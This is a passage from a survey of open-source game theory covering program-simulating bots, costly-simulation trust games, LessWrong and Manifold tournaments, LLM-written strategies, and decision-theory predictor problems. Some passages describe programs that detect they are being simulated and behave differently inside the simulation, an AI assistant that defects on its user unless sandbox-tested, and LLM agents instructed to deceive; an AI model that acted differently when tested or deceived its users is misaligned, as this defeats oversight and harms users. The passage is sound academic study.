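Failed searches are a more serious problem because they use up a program's whole proof budget. PrudentBot's second search fails against CooperateBot, so if search time were deducted from players' payoffs, PrudentBot would face its largest deductions against the opponents it is meant to exploit. If such a deduction exceeded 1, the gain from exploiting CooperateBot, nobody would submit PrudentBot, and the good mixture would disappear. A programmer could avoid this by having PrudentBot stop as soon as it proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, which takes only a short proof for CooperateBot.

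The result also depends on PrudentBot costing more than FairBot. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) instead models evolution with a flat fee for deliberation. Players can signal to each other before they act, and every strategy incurs the fee except one that always signals and cooperates and one that never signals and always defects. When the fee is high, the game reduces to unconditional cooperators and defectors. If FairBot and PrudentBot both incurred a flat fee of m in Garrabrant's game, two PrudentBots would be in equilibrium without randomizing for any m up to 1. Each would get 2 − m, while CooperateBot would get 0 against them and DefectBot 1, and switching to FairBot would save nothing.

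### Paying to simulate one opponent

So far the players have been able to examine each other, but often only one can. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of an auction, where the auctioneer may announce the algorithm that picks the winner while the bidders reveal nothing about their own algorithms.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies this one-sided case by giving one player in an ordinary two-player game an extra action, "simulate". A player who chooses it gives up a fixed amount of payoff, learns exactly what the other player is about to do, and then makes the best reply. The other player can't tell whether they are being simulated. Because nobody simulates the simulator, there is no endless regress of players simulating each other.

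In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If she trusts the assistant and it cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses all $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If she walks out, neither gains or loses anything. Once Alice trusts the assistant, Bobble gains more if the assistant defects, so without simulation she walks out.

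Suppose Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run Bobble's assistant in a sandbox first. If the assistant always cooperated, she would save the money and trust it without testing. But then Bobble would do better with an assistant that defects. So in the cooperative equilibrium both sides randomize.

Let q be the probability that the assistant defects. In thousands of dollars, trusting it blindly gives Alice 25 − 125q on average. Simulating it gives her 25(1 − q) − 7, because she pays the programmer every time but never gets robbed. The two are equal at q = 0.07. Bobble gets 25 from an assistant that cooperates and 150 from one that defects, but only if Alice trusts the defector blindly. Bobble is therefore indifferent between the two when Alice trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five. On average Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000.

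The same calculation works for other prices.

| Price of simulating | The assistant defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 83% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 83% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 83% | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| $25,000 | at least 20% | never | 0 | 0 |

Alice doesn't simulate more often as simulation gets cheaper, because her rate has to keep Bobble indifferent and Bobble doesn't pay for the simulation. Instead, the price changes how often Bobble defects. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. In any such game, there are finitely many prices at which the equilibria can change character. Between one such price and the next, the simulator's strategy can stay the same while the simulated player's changes linearly with the price. In the example, the cooperative equilibrium breaks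 down when simulation costs $20,000.

Garrabrant's mixture works in much the same way. The share of CooperateBots equals the charge, because PrudentBot needs someone to exploit. The assistant likewise defects in proportion to the price of checking, because Alice needs defections to detect. When checking costs money, some players must misbehave or free-ride in equilibrium, or nobody would pay to check.

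The bad outcome also remains possible. At a price of $7,000, there are equilibria in which Alice walks out without simulating and the assistant defects at least 72% of the time.

### When cheap simulation helps and when it hurts

One-sided simulation wouldn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. A simulator in this model always plays its best reply, which is to defect whatever the opponent does. FairBot supports cooperation because it cooperates with a cooperator even though defecting would give it a higher payoff, and a player who chooses only after seeing the simulation's result has no reason to do the same.

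Simulation does help where the only obstacle is that one player can't trust the other. Kovařík and colleagues call a game a generalized trust game if letting the player to be simulated visibly commit to an action first would make both players better off than in any ordinary equilibrium. The game with Bobble is an example. They prove that in these games, apart from some with ties, simulation at a low enough price creates an equilibrium better for both players than any the game has without it.

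In games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the option to simulate can never hurt the simulator or help the player being simulated. Oesterheld gave Filan a similar explanation for why trading firms keep their programs secret.

More surprisingly, the option can hurt the player who has it. Take this game, in which Alice may simulate Bob.

| Alice's move | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
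|---|---|---|
| Up | Alice 0, Bob 3 | Alice 1, Bob 2 |
| Down | Alice 2, Bob 1 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, so without simulation he plays left, and she plays down and gets 2. If simulation is free, there is a second equilibrium in which Bob plays right because he expects Alice to simulate him and respond with up. He then gets 2 instead of 1, and she gets 1 instead of 2. If somebody paid her to simulate, only the second equilibrium would remain. Alice was better off not knowing Bob's move, because he then couldn't commit to playing right.

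Both players can also end up worse off when one can simulate the other. Suppose Alice and Bob can start a business together that earns them 100 each. Bob then protects the profits with a random four-letter password. If Alice guesses it, she gets 200 and he gets −10, but if she guesses wrong, she goes to prison and gets −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so she doesn't try. But if she can simulate Bob for less than 100, she can learn the password and profit from stealing the money. Bob foresees this and refuses to start the business.

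In some games an intermediate price is best, because one player refuses to take part if the other always simulates, and the other refuses if simulation is never worthwhile. Kovařík and colleagues prove that no efficient method can determine in general whether simulation makes both players better off, unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false. Games with randomly drawn payoffs are much easier to analyse. When the price of simulation is low, finding all their equilibria takes time proportional to the number of outcomes.

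### Opponents with private dice

In the Bobble example, Alice's simulation predicted whatever the assistant would do, even if it chose at random. A real program might use a source of randomness that nobody can predict, such as a physical device. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets the simulator learn only the probabilities of the opponent's actions.

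In the simple trust game, any price above zero for simulating Bob's robot removes the benefit of being able to simulate it. If Alice trusts the robot and it cooperates, she and Bob get $20,000 each. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and he gains $100,000. Suppose Bob plans to submit a robot that always cooperates. A robot that cooperates 99% of the time is better for him, and if Alice simulates it she will still trust it. The same goes for 98%, and so on down to 83.3%, where trusting the robot is worth nothing to her on average and she can't recover what she paid for the simulation. Alice can predict all this, so she never simulates, and she walks out as she would have done without the option.

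Cooperation returns if Alice can trust the robot partially. Suppose that under partial trust, each of them gains $10,000 if the robot cooperates, but she loses only $25,000 to Bob if it defects. Bob then has a reason to keep the robot's probability of cooperating at about 88%, because below that Alice would switch from full to partial trust, which is worth less to him. If simulating the robot costs $2,000, there is an equilibrium in which Bob submits the 88% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates in about 31% of cases and otherwise trusts the robot partially. On average, she gains about $3,400 and he gains about $17,200.

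Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning the probabilities can't make both players better off in games where the robot sees Alice's move before choosing its own, provided the robot never picks a reply when another would be better for both. They also find games where simulation helps players who must coordinate as well as trust each other.

Unpredictable randomness helps the two business partners. If Bob's program draws the password from a physical random source, Alice can learn from simulating it only that all 456,976 passwords are equally likely, so the money is safe and Bob can agree to start the business.

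## Tournaments and programs with time limits

Real contests between programs have to end, so their organisers set time limits. A limit ensures that every match halts, but it also gives programs a new way to harm each other. A program that simulates its opponent does so on its own time, so a slow opponent can use up all of that time.

### Random programs win in 2013

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran an open-source prisoner's dilemma tournament on LessWrong. Each entry was a function written in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, that received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to cooperate or defect. Every program played each of the others once, and the winner received half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

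A program that crashed or ran out of time received the payoff for cooperating, and its opponent received the payoff for playing against a defector. The table shows a player's payoff.

| Player's program | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects | Opponent gives no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives no answer | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A player always scores one point more by defecting than by giving no answer. Its score is the same whether its opponent defects or gives no answer, so Mennen expected nobody to gain by making other programs run past the time limit.

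Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) lists 21 entries, and the top three ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. Margaret Sy's winning program defected 80% of the time and scored 39 points. The next two each defected 50% of the time. If all 21 programs had cooperated, each would have scored 40.

Luck mattered a great deal because each pair met only once. The three CooperateBots behaved identically but scored 24, 26 and 28. When one reader reran the tournament 100 times, the ranking changed.

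| Entrant | What the program did | Score | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | defected 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| rpglover64 | tossed a fair coin | 38 | 32.0 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | tossed a fair coin | 36 | 32.5 |
| selbram | simulated, but defected against everyone | 34 | 36.2 |
| Quinn | usually waited nine seconds, then defected | 33 | 37.1 |

Programs that acted randomly were hard for simulators to predict, because such a program can cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the match. Some simulators also had bugs. One crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code.

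### Waiting nine seconds

Quinn's program cooperated with the three CooperateBots. Against everyone else it waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent that ran it once could still finish within the ten-second limit, but one that ran it twice needed 18 seconds and exceeded the limit. The program entered by HonoreDB ran each opponent twice, so it scored 0 against Quinn's instead of the 1 for mutual defection.

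Quinn expected such opponents to discover that the program was hostile and defect anyway. Quinn would then get 1 with or without the delay, but the delay would take a point from a rival. Taking that point helps a player who wants to finish first, though not one who only wants a high score, and one point separated first place from second. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* suggests that, in principle, organisers should pay entrants in proportion to their points. It concedes that this is impractical and that tournaments will usually reward rank.

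Stalling may also have lost Quinn points. HonoreDB's program cooperated with selbram's, which defected against everyone, so Quinn might have earned 3 points against HonoreDB's program instead of 1 by defecting quickly. Stalling doesn't explain why Quinn came first in the reruns either, because a program earns no more against an opponent that overruns the time limit than against one that defects.

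Other readers proposed harsher versions. Hawkbot would wait 9.999 seconds before defecting. Another program would loop forever whenever its opponent's code was very short, on the assumption that such an opponent was probably a dummy in a simulation. A third would deliberately run out of time against everyone except one secret ally, so that no other opponent could score more than 1 against it.

The obvious defence is to put a timer on every simulation. The four longest entries did this by running each simulation in a separate thread that they could stop. Against such a program, Hawkbot does no better than DefectBot.

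### Simulating later rounds

In the 2014 tournament on LessWrong, each match was 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The 11 entries were Haskell programs with five seconds for each move. Running out of time counted as defecting. Programs couldn't read each other's code, but they could run an opponent from any point in a match, with a time limit of their choice. After each stage the organiser eliminated the lower-scoring half, and he ran the whole contest 1,000 times.

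CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied for first place. In 963 of the 1,000 runs they shared the win with a third program, VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot. All three simulated later rounds to check whether the opponent would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would.

Two such programs can simulate each other without running forever, because each simulation starts in a later round and there is nothing to simulate after round 100. But they can still be very slow. If each program simulated its opponent once for each later round, the last round would take one run, the round before it two, the one before that four, and round 1 would take 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹. DavidMonRoBot avoided this by simulating for only a few hundred milliseconds per move, which also made it less likely that an opponent would time out while simulating it.

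### Disqualification makes traps more dangerous

Later organisers punished programs more severely for exceeding the time limit. In Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, a contest on a prediction-market website, a program that took more than a second to answer lost the whole tournament. Isaac King, the organiser, then restarted the tournament without that program. Of the 62 entries, all single lines of JavaScript, 42 remained. Most of the others had syntax errors or broke the rules, but King removed one for simulating a particular opponent.

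A program that simulated its opponents still won. Multicore's entry scored 85 points, one more than each program would have got if all had cooperated. It simulated the opponent's next move and how the opponent would respond to two defections in a row. If the opponent would cooperate on the next move but punish the defections, Multicore's program played tit-for-tat. Otherwise it defected. Ordinary tit-for-tat came tenth with 66 points, and DefectBot came 26th with 57.

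The winning code also avoids the regress. When it runs an opponent, it supplies the text of tit-for-tat in place of its own, so an opponent that simulates in return runs tit-for-tat, which does no simulation. Multicore also wrote a separate simulation routine, because some entries could detect the one King provided and behave differently inside it.

For its second tournament, Manifold dropped disqualification. A program that overran got 0 for that game, and its opponent got 3 whether it had cooperated or defected. This meant one trap could no longer get a program disqualified, but it made stalling much more attractive than in 2013. Quinn got only 1 when an opponent overran, and would have got 3 under these rules. The organiser provided a simulation function with its own timer, but one entrant found that even simple opponents regularly failed to answer within 200 milliseconds.

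*The Darwin Game* (2020), organised by the LessWrong user lsusr, also disqualified programs that got stuck. In each round, two programs each chose a number from 0 to 5 and scored that number only if the two added up to 5 or less. Programs could read and run each other, so an entrant could submit one that looped forever if it detected that it was being simulated. The program simulating it would then exceed the time limit and be disqualified.

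Multicore also entered this contest, with a program that simulated only opponents whose code contained at most two opening parentheses. A program needs those two to define its required functions, which leaves none for calling the tools that detect a simulation or generate random numbers. Like the cautious tests in the first section, this test rejects many harmless programs. It also doesn't guarantee halting, since an endless loop needs no parentheses, and Multicore suspected that somebody could write a trap that passed it.

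The strict time limit also discouraged simulators. One entrant planned to simulate 100 to 1,000 turns against each opponent with several candidate strategies. But if an opponent used even half of its own permitted time, testing more than one candidate would have taken too long. He gave up the plan and then falsely told other players that he had submitted a program that crashed simulators.

### Why two BudgetBots defect

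A program that puts a timer on each simulation can always answer in time. The simplest example is BudgetBot, from *A failed solution to open-source game theory*. It runs its opponent for up to one second and copies the answer, or defects if no answer comes.

```
def budgetbot(opponent):
    try:
        with timeout(1):
            return opponent(budgetbot)
    except Timeout:
        return "defect"
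```

This program is the step-limited simulator from the first section with a clock in place of the step count. Suppose Alice and Bob both submit it, and each call takes a millisecond to start. Alice's program sets an alarm for one second and runs Bob's. The simulated copy of Bob's program starts a millisecond later, so its alarm is due at 1.001 seconds. It runs a copy of Alice's program, whose alarm is due at 1.002 seconds, and so on. After one second, about 1,000 programs are waiting and none has an answer. The outermost alarm goes off first and stops all the simulations, so Alice's program defects, and Bob's does the same.

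Unequal time limits don't help. If Bob sets a two-second limit, Alice's program still times out after one second and defects. When Bob's program simulates hers, the simulated copy also times out after about a second and defects, so Bob's program copies the defection before reaching its own limit.

Two BudgetBots are not in equilibrium, because each player gets 1 and either could get 2 by switching to CooperateBot, which the other BudgetBot would have time to simulate and copy.

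If BudgetBot cooperated when the time ran out, two copies would cooperate with each other, but an opponent could wait slightly longer than a second, defect, and get 3. TwoFacedTit, one of the 2014 entries, had this weakness because it was designed to cooperate whenever a simulation took more than ten milliseconds.

Nested alarms also caused a bug before the 2014 tournament. A test program called TrollBot ran an opponent for ten milliseconds, and the opponent ran an endless simulation of its own with the same limit. The outer alarm went off first, as it should, but the tournament software delivered it to the inner timer. The opponent therefore acted as if its own simulation had timed out, and cooperated. TrollBot did the opposite of the move this run produced and won 500 to 0.

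BudgetBot can also exploit a cooperative program without being designed to. The examining program from the same post treats BudgetBot's simulation as if it had already returned "cooperate". That removes the only slow step, so the examining program approves BudgetBot and cooperates. In the actual match, BudgetBot has to run the whole examining program. If that takes more than a second, BudgetBot defects and gets 3, while the examining program gets 0.

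How often BudgetBot times out against the ε-grounded FairBot depends on ε and the computer's speed, so the post's warning that it will time out just as readily does not always hold. At a millisecond per call, BudgetBot reaches about 500 copies of the grounded program in a second, and each has a chance ε of ending the chain. With ε = 0.01, BudgetBot times out in fewer than one match in 150. With ε = 0.001, it times out in about 61% of matches.

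### Passing down an allowance of steps

A comment on the post proposes a different kind of limit. Each program starts with a fixed allowance of computing steps, which the comment calls "gas", and has to give part of it to any program it simulates. The simulated program can pass on part of its share in turn. Here is a version of the simulator that keeps ten steps for itself:

```
def passer(opponent):
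    answer = run(opponent, passer, all_but_ten_steps)
    if answer is None:
        return default
    return answer
```

`run` simulates the opponent, giving it passer's code and all but ten of the remaining steps, and returns `None` if the opponent runs out of steps before choosing an action. With a limit of 1,000 steps, Alice's program gives 990 to Bob's, which gives 980 to another copy of Alice's, and so on. The 99th simulated program has ten steps and none to pass on, so its simulation fails at once and it plays its default action, which every program above it copies.

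BudgetBot's alarms all last one second, so the program that starts first runs out of time first. Here each program has fewer steps than the one that called it, so the innermost runs out of steps first, and its default decides the match. Two copies therefore both cooperate or both defect, depending on the default, and they halt within their allowance. This also works with more than two players, because a program that simulates several opponents has to divide its steps among them.

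Cooperating by default is dangerous if the opponent wastes steps. Suppose Bob's program, Waster, idles for 995 steps and then defects. It can finish in the match, which allows 1,000 steps, but Alice's program simulates it for only 990. The simulation ends without a result, so her program plays its default. The table shows what passer gets with each default.

| Opponent | Passer's payoff if it cooperates by default | Passer's payoff if it defects by default |
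|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 2 | 1 |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| Waster | 0 | 1 |

A simulating program can make Waster harder to write by passing on more of its steps, but it can't rule Waster out, because it always has to keep some steps for itself.

When the two programs have different defaults, a small change in the step limit can also reverse the payoffs. Suppose Alice's passer cooperates by default and Bob's defects by default. With 1,000 steps, the innermost program in Alice's chain is a copy of Bob's, so her program defects. The innermost program in Bob's chain is a copy of hers, so his cooperates. Alice gets 3 and Bob gets 0. With 1,010 steps, each chain is one program longer, so Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 3.

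One remedy is to let programs read how many steps they have left. Passer could then cooperate if it had too few steps to simulate anyone, and defect if an opponent with plenty of steps failed to return a move. Two copies of Passer would still cooperate, and Waster would get only 1. But Bob could submit a program that defects if it has exactly 1,000 steps and otherwise cooperates. In Alice's simulation, Bob's program has 990 steps and cooperates, so her program cooperates too, but in the match Bob's program has 1,000 steps and defects.

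Bob can do this only because he knows the allowance in advance. The organiser of another LessWrong contest planned to tell players only that they would have between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds per turn, partly to keep programs from recognising simulations by their time limits. An organiser could hide a step limit in the same way, by drawing it at random between 10,000 and 100,000 after everyone has submitted and giving both programs the same number. Bob's program may act differently with different allowances, but Alice's passer always copies what Bob's program would do with ten fewer steps, so the differences between their moves almost cancel out over the whole range. If overrunning scores no more than cooperating, as in 2013, no program can get Bob more than about 2.0001 on average against a passer that cooperates by default, and CooperateBot gets him 2.

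The random allowance serves the same purpose as random stopping in the grounded FairBot, but with a fixed limit on the running time. This limit also lets Bob gain that extra ten-thousandth of a point, because a program with more than 99,990 steps can detect that it is not in a simulation.

### Programs written by language models

People wrote the tournament entries, and many of them struggled with the programming. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had large language models write the programs instead.

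The researchers first tested whether models can predict what a program will do from its code alone. For each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model had to say whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% after they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. Models made more mistakes on strategies that used randomness. Newer models are much stronger than any in the study.

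Reading code in this way, without simulating the program or proving anything about it, can give a quick answer about a program that would take very long to run. The answer may be wrong, so a player who relies on it will sometimes cooperate with a defector.

In the main experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 played each other. Each wrote a Python program that received the opponent's code and played ten rounds. Each agent then rewrote its program after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results. This happened ten times per run, with ten runs for each pairing. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and can take each other's coins.

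Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced how much each program used the opponent's code while it ran. The programs did this most in the first version and much less afterwards. The agents still reacted to each other, but they did so when rewriting their programs instead of having the programs analyse code during play. Only about 10% of later versions showed no response to the opponent's previous program. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and came to resemble tit-for-tat.

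One program in the Coin Game did simulate its opponent. For each move it could make, it predicted the opponent's reply and chose the move with the best resulting score. It assumed the opponent would take the best immediate option and didn't run the opponent's code, so its simulation couldn't cause the opponent to simulate it in return.

The study measures the programs' complexity, strategies and use of the opponent's code, but not how often they fail to halt. Programs like tit-for-tat, which respond only to earlier moves, can't get stuck simulating each other. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how language models would handle the regress if they wrote programs that ran each other.

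Agents instructed to deceive did not score much better than their opponents, and all three types did best against the cooperative agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to model a population in which more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, the agents that maximised their payoff always displaced the other two types.

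## When one agent can compute far longer than the other

The tournaments gave all programs in a contest the same time limit. A player with far more time than the opponent can do better, as Bob does in the factoring game when his discount rate falls, but the extra time can also hurt a player whose opponent knows about it.

Wei Dai's *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* reprints a January 2011 post with an example in which Alice and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma once. Alice has to decide within 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Bob has 3^^^3 steps, which is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes. Both players know both limits.

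Both agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai proposed in 2009. For each possible action, a UDT agent supposes that its decision algorithm outputs that action and works out what else would then be true. It then picks the action with the best result. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) applies this to two identical agents. They cooperate because each gets 2 if their shared algorithm outputs "cooperate" and 1 if it outputs "defect".

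While Bob works out the consequences of his two actions, he is likely to run Alice's program to the end, which she doesn't have time to do with his. This proves what she does. He can then prove that defecting gives him one more than cooperating, so he defects. Dai calls this unintentional simulation, because Bob doesn't set out to simulate Alice and runs her program only as one way of proving things about her.

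Alice can't run Bob's program, but the argument in the last paragraph is short enough for her to follow. She expects Bob to defect whatever she does, so she defects too, and each gets 1.

Critch's proof-based programs avoid this outcome and cooperate even when their proof budgets are very unequal. This is because each program cooperates once it has proved that the other will, whereas Bob uses his proof to find his best reply.

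In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice's defection only saves her from getting 0. In other games the weaker player comes out ahead. Soares and Fallenstein describe one in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human knows the agent can simulate people accurately, so the human writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, because any higher number would leave both with nothing.

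*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015), by the LessWrong user Gram_Stone, reduces the game to two moves. With $3 available, a player can cooperate by asking for $1 or defect by asking for $2.

| Alice's move | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Alice 1, Bob 1 | Alice 1, Bob 2 |
| Defects | Alice 2, Bob 1 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

If Bob can predict Alice, she defects, he cooperates, and she gets twice as much as he does. If his predictions are right with probability p, Alice gets 2p on average by defecting and 1 by cooperating, so she does better by defecting whenever he is right more than half the time. Readers pointed out that this game is closer to Chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

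### The agent that simulates its predictor

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

A UDT agent that can't work out the prediction takes only the opaque box. If its algorithm outputs that choice, an accurate predictor has foreseen it, and the agent gets the million. Gary Drescher, who worked on decision theory with Dai and others, proposed a version in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The reasoning then goes as follows:

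1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. It treats the contents as settled. If the box is full, taking both boxes gives $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both gives $1,000 instead of nothing.
3. The agent therefore takes both boxes, whatever it has learned.
4. The predictor can't run the agent to the end, but it can prove from the agent's code that the agent will reason like this. It leaves the opaque box empty.

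The agent knows exactly what is in the box and gets $1,000. With less computing power, it would have got the million.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) gives a formal version with two proof systems, Peano Arithmetic and the set theory ZFC. ZFC is stronger and can prove that everything Peano Arithmetic proves is true. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, and so on down, and takes the action from the first proof it finds.

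In the first case, the predictor searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic without limit, and the agent searches for proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length. The agent can prove that the box is full if and only if it takes only that box, so it takes only that box and gets the million. In the second case, the predictor has the limited search in ZFC and the agent has the unlimited search in Peano Arithmetic. The agent can retrace the predictor's whole search, and the predictor has a short proof that the agent will take both boxes, so the agent gets $1,000.

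This comparison changes the axioms as well as the computing power. In the second case the agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, and a commenter on the post notes that taking both boxes is therefore defensible. The agent also has to go through infinitely many proofs before it settles for $1,000, so, like Barasz and colleagues' FairBot, it isn't a program in the usual sense.

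### Why a short computation has influence

A simpler variant of Newcomb's problem, which Dai described in 2010, isolates the effect of computing time. The predictor simulates the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and fills the opaque box only if the simulated agent chooses that box alone within those steps. The agent itself has 10²⁰⁰ steps, free of charge. Here is what four simple programs would get:

| Steps before choosing | Takes | Payoff |
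|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | opaque box only | $1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | both boxes | $1,000 |
| 10¹⁵⁰ | opaque box only | $0 |
| 10¹⁵⁰ | both boxes | $1,000 |

The first and third programs make the same choice, but the predictor has time to see only the first one make it.

Neither the cost of computation nor halting explains the quick program's advantage. Nobody pays for steps here. If a trillion steps cost a dollar, a cheaper computer would make long computations more attractive. In Dai's problem, a better computer for the agent changes nothing, and the third program would need a more powerful predictor. All four programs halt, and the predictor would stop simulating after 10¹⁰⁰ steps even if the agent ran forever.

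Deciding early gives an agent an advantage because other agents can work out its choice and respond to it. Writers on this subject call a choice "early" if it takes little computation, whatever the time on the clock. An agent that decides early can still decide to wait, but one that has waited can't go back and decide early, according to a comment on Abram Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (2017). However, an agent that has computed little knows little about what its choice will lead to.

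Being predictable can also be a disadvantage. In another of Dai's problems, the predictor spends 10¹⁰⁰ steps guessing which of a million boxes the agent will choose, and puts $1 million in every box except that one. The agent has 10¹⁰⁰ + 10⁵⁰ steps and wants to make a choice the predictor can't work out. If it had private dice, it could pick at random and would lose one time in a million. Without them, it needs a computation that is hard to predict.

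Some people consider problems like these unfair because the payoff depends partly on how the agent reaches its choice, whereas in the ordinary Newcomb's problem it depends only on the choice and a prediction of it. In the discussion *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*, Dai replied that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and that this one came out of bargaining problems like the game with numbers up to 10. Another participant imagined a long series of such problems in which the predictor learns from earlier ones. An agent that always took only the opaque box would then get the million however long it computed, because its track record would make it predictable, as a short computation also can.

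### Turning into another program

Dai's remedy, UDT2, lets an agent choose which program to become and how long to think before becoming it. In the prisoner's dilemma with unequal limits, Alice would turn herself into a program that Dai calls K. K simulates the original Alice and Bob up to a time limit and cooperates only if both turn themselves into K before the limit.

Bob may still simulate Alice, but now he discovers a rule instead of a fixed move. If he becomes K in time, both players cooperate and he gets 2; otherwise K defects and he gets at most 1, so he becomes K. Like CliqueBot, K cooperates only with one particular program, but Bob can copy that program's text from his simulation of Alice. He has to do this quickly because K runs on Alice's computer and can follow him for fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ steps, so most of his 3^^^3 steps are useless here.

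UDT2 relies on a component that keeps refining its estimates of which mathematical statements are true. At regular intervals, the agent interrupts this component and uses the current estimates to compare all the programs it could become at that moment. One option is to let the component run for another interval and then compare again, so the agent also decides how long to think.

Dai thought that UDT2 also solved Drescher's problem and his own two variants, but he left out the details and had no precise formulation. He later wrote that he wasn't very happy with UDT2. Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) describes a deeper difficulty: under UDT, agents should choose a policy before they learn anything, but thinking is a way of learning, and a UDT2 agent has to think a little before it can choose. Its early estimates must be good enough to show at least how bad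 they are, or the agent may stop thinking too soon and become a poor program. Logical induction, which Demski considers the best available theory of such estimates, guarantees essentially nothing about the early ones.

### Choosing a policy before thinking further

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) describes an agent that uses a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent first runs the inductor for a short time, fixed in advance, and uses the rough probabilities to choose a policy, which states how to act on whatever a longer run turns up. The agent then completes the longer run and follows the policy.

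Suppose the agent can compute for a trillion steps, the predictor for a billion, and the early stage takes a million. At the end of that stage, the agent doesn't yet know what the predictor will do, but it can tell that predictors tend to be right. It adopts the policy of taking only the opaque box, whatever it learns later. The predictor has time to reproduce this choice, so it fills the box. The agent may then simulate the predictor and confirm that the $1 million is there, but it still leaves the $1,000 behind.

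The best policy depends on how the predictor responds to probabilities. If it fills the opaque box whenever the agent is at least 95% likely to take only that box, the agent can take both boxes 5% of the time and gain $50 on average. If the amount it puts in is instead proportional to that probability, each percentage point added to the chance of taking both boxes costs the agent $10,000 and gains it $10 on average, so the agent should always take only the opaque box.

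Bob could use the same method against Alice. A reply in *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* suggests a policy of thinking for longer and then copying the move he predicts Alice will make, as the simulator does. Alice then does best by cooperating. Bob has to think for long enough to come up with this policy, but he must adopt it before he has proved what Alice will do, and can then use all the time he has left. The reply concludes that agents should think for as long as they can and decide early only how they will use the results.

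Nobody has a principled way to decide how long the early stage should be. If it is too short, the agent bases its policy on nonsense, and if it is too long, the agent learns the fact it needed not to know before it chooses, so the method fails. In the example, the early stage had to be well under a billion steps, but an agent that doesn't know the predictor's limit can't be sure its early stage is short enough. Demski himself calls the method a dirty trick. The agent is also stuck with its policy, even if later thinking would have produced a better one.

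For agents that rely on proofs, there may be no suitable length. Suppose the agent could stop and take the opaque box at any point in its search. To see that it should stop now, it needs to prove that the predictor still has time to follow it. It also needs to prove that the predictor makes no mistakes within the predictor's time limit, because otherwise it can't rule out getting the money from both boxes. The agent has to find the first proof early, but finding the second takes a long search. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* argues that, because of the bounded version of Löb's theorem, the two proofs are very unlikely to be available at the same moment. A logical inductor probably has such a moment, because it can learn from experience to trust a predictor with stronger axioms.

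Policy selection fails on at least one problem however long the early stage is. Demski's agents occasionally try out a policy at random to learn what it does. In the problem called Troll Bridge, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of these experiments, and otherwise lets the agent cross safely. Demski is fairly sure that the agent ends up refusing to cross except as an experiment, because an argument using Löb's theorem convinces it that crossing would always destroy the bridge. The early stage in his scheme grows with the agent's computing power, so making it shorter only delays when the agent finds this argument.

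### Racing to commit first

If both players try to decide early, each wants to settle on a policy first so that the other has to adapt to it. Demski describes the result as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". A whole policy is harder to choose than a single action, and the race leaves less time to choose it. In the game with numbers up to 10, two players who each settle on 9 before considering the other get nothing, while two who write 5 get $5 each.

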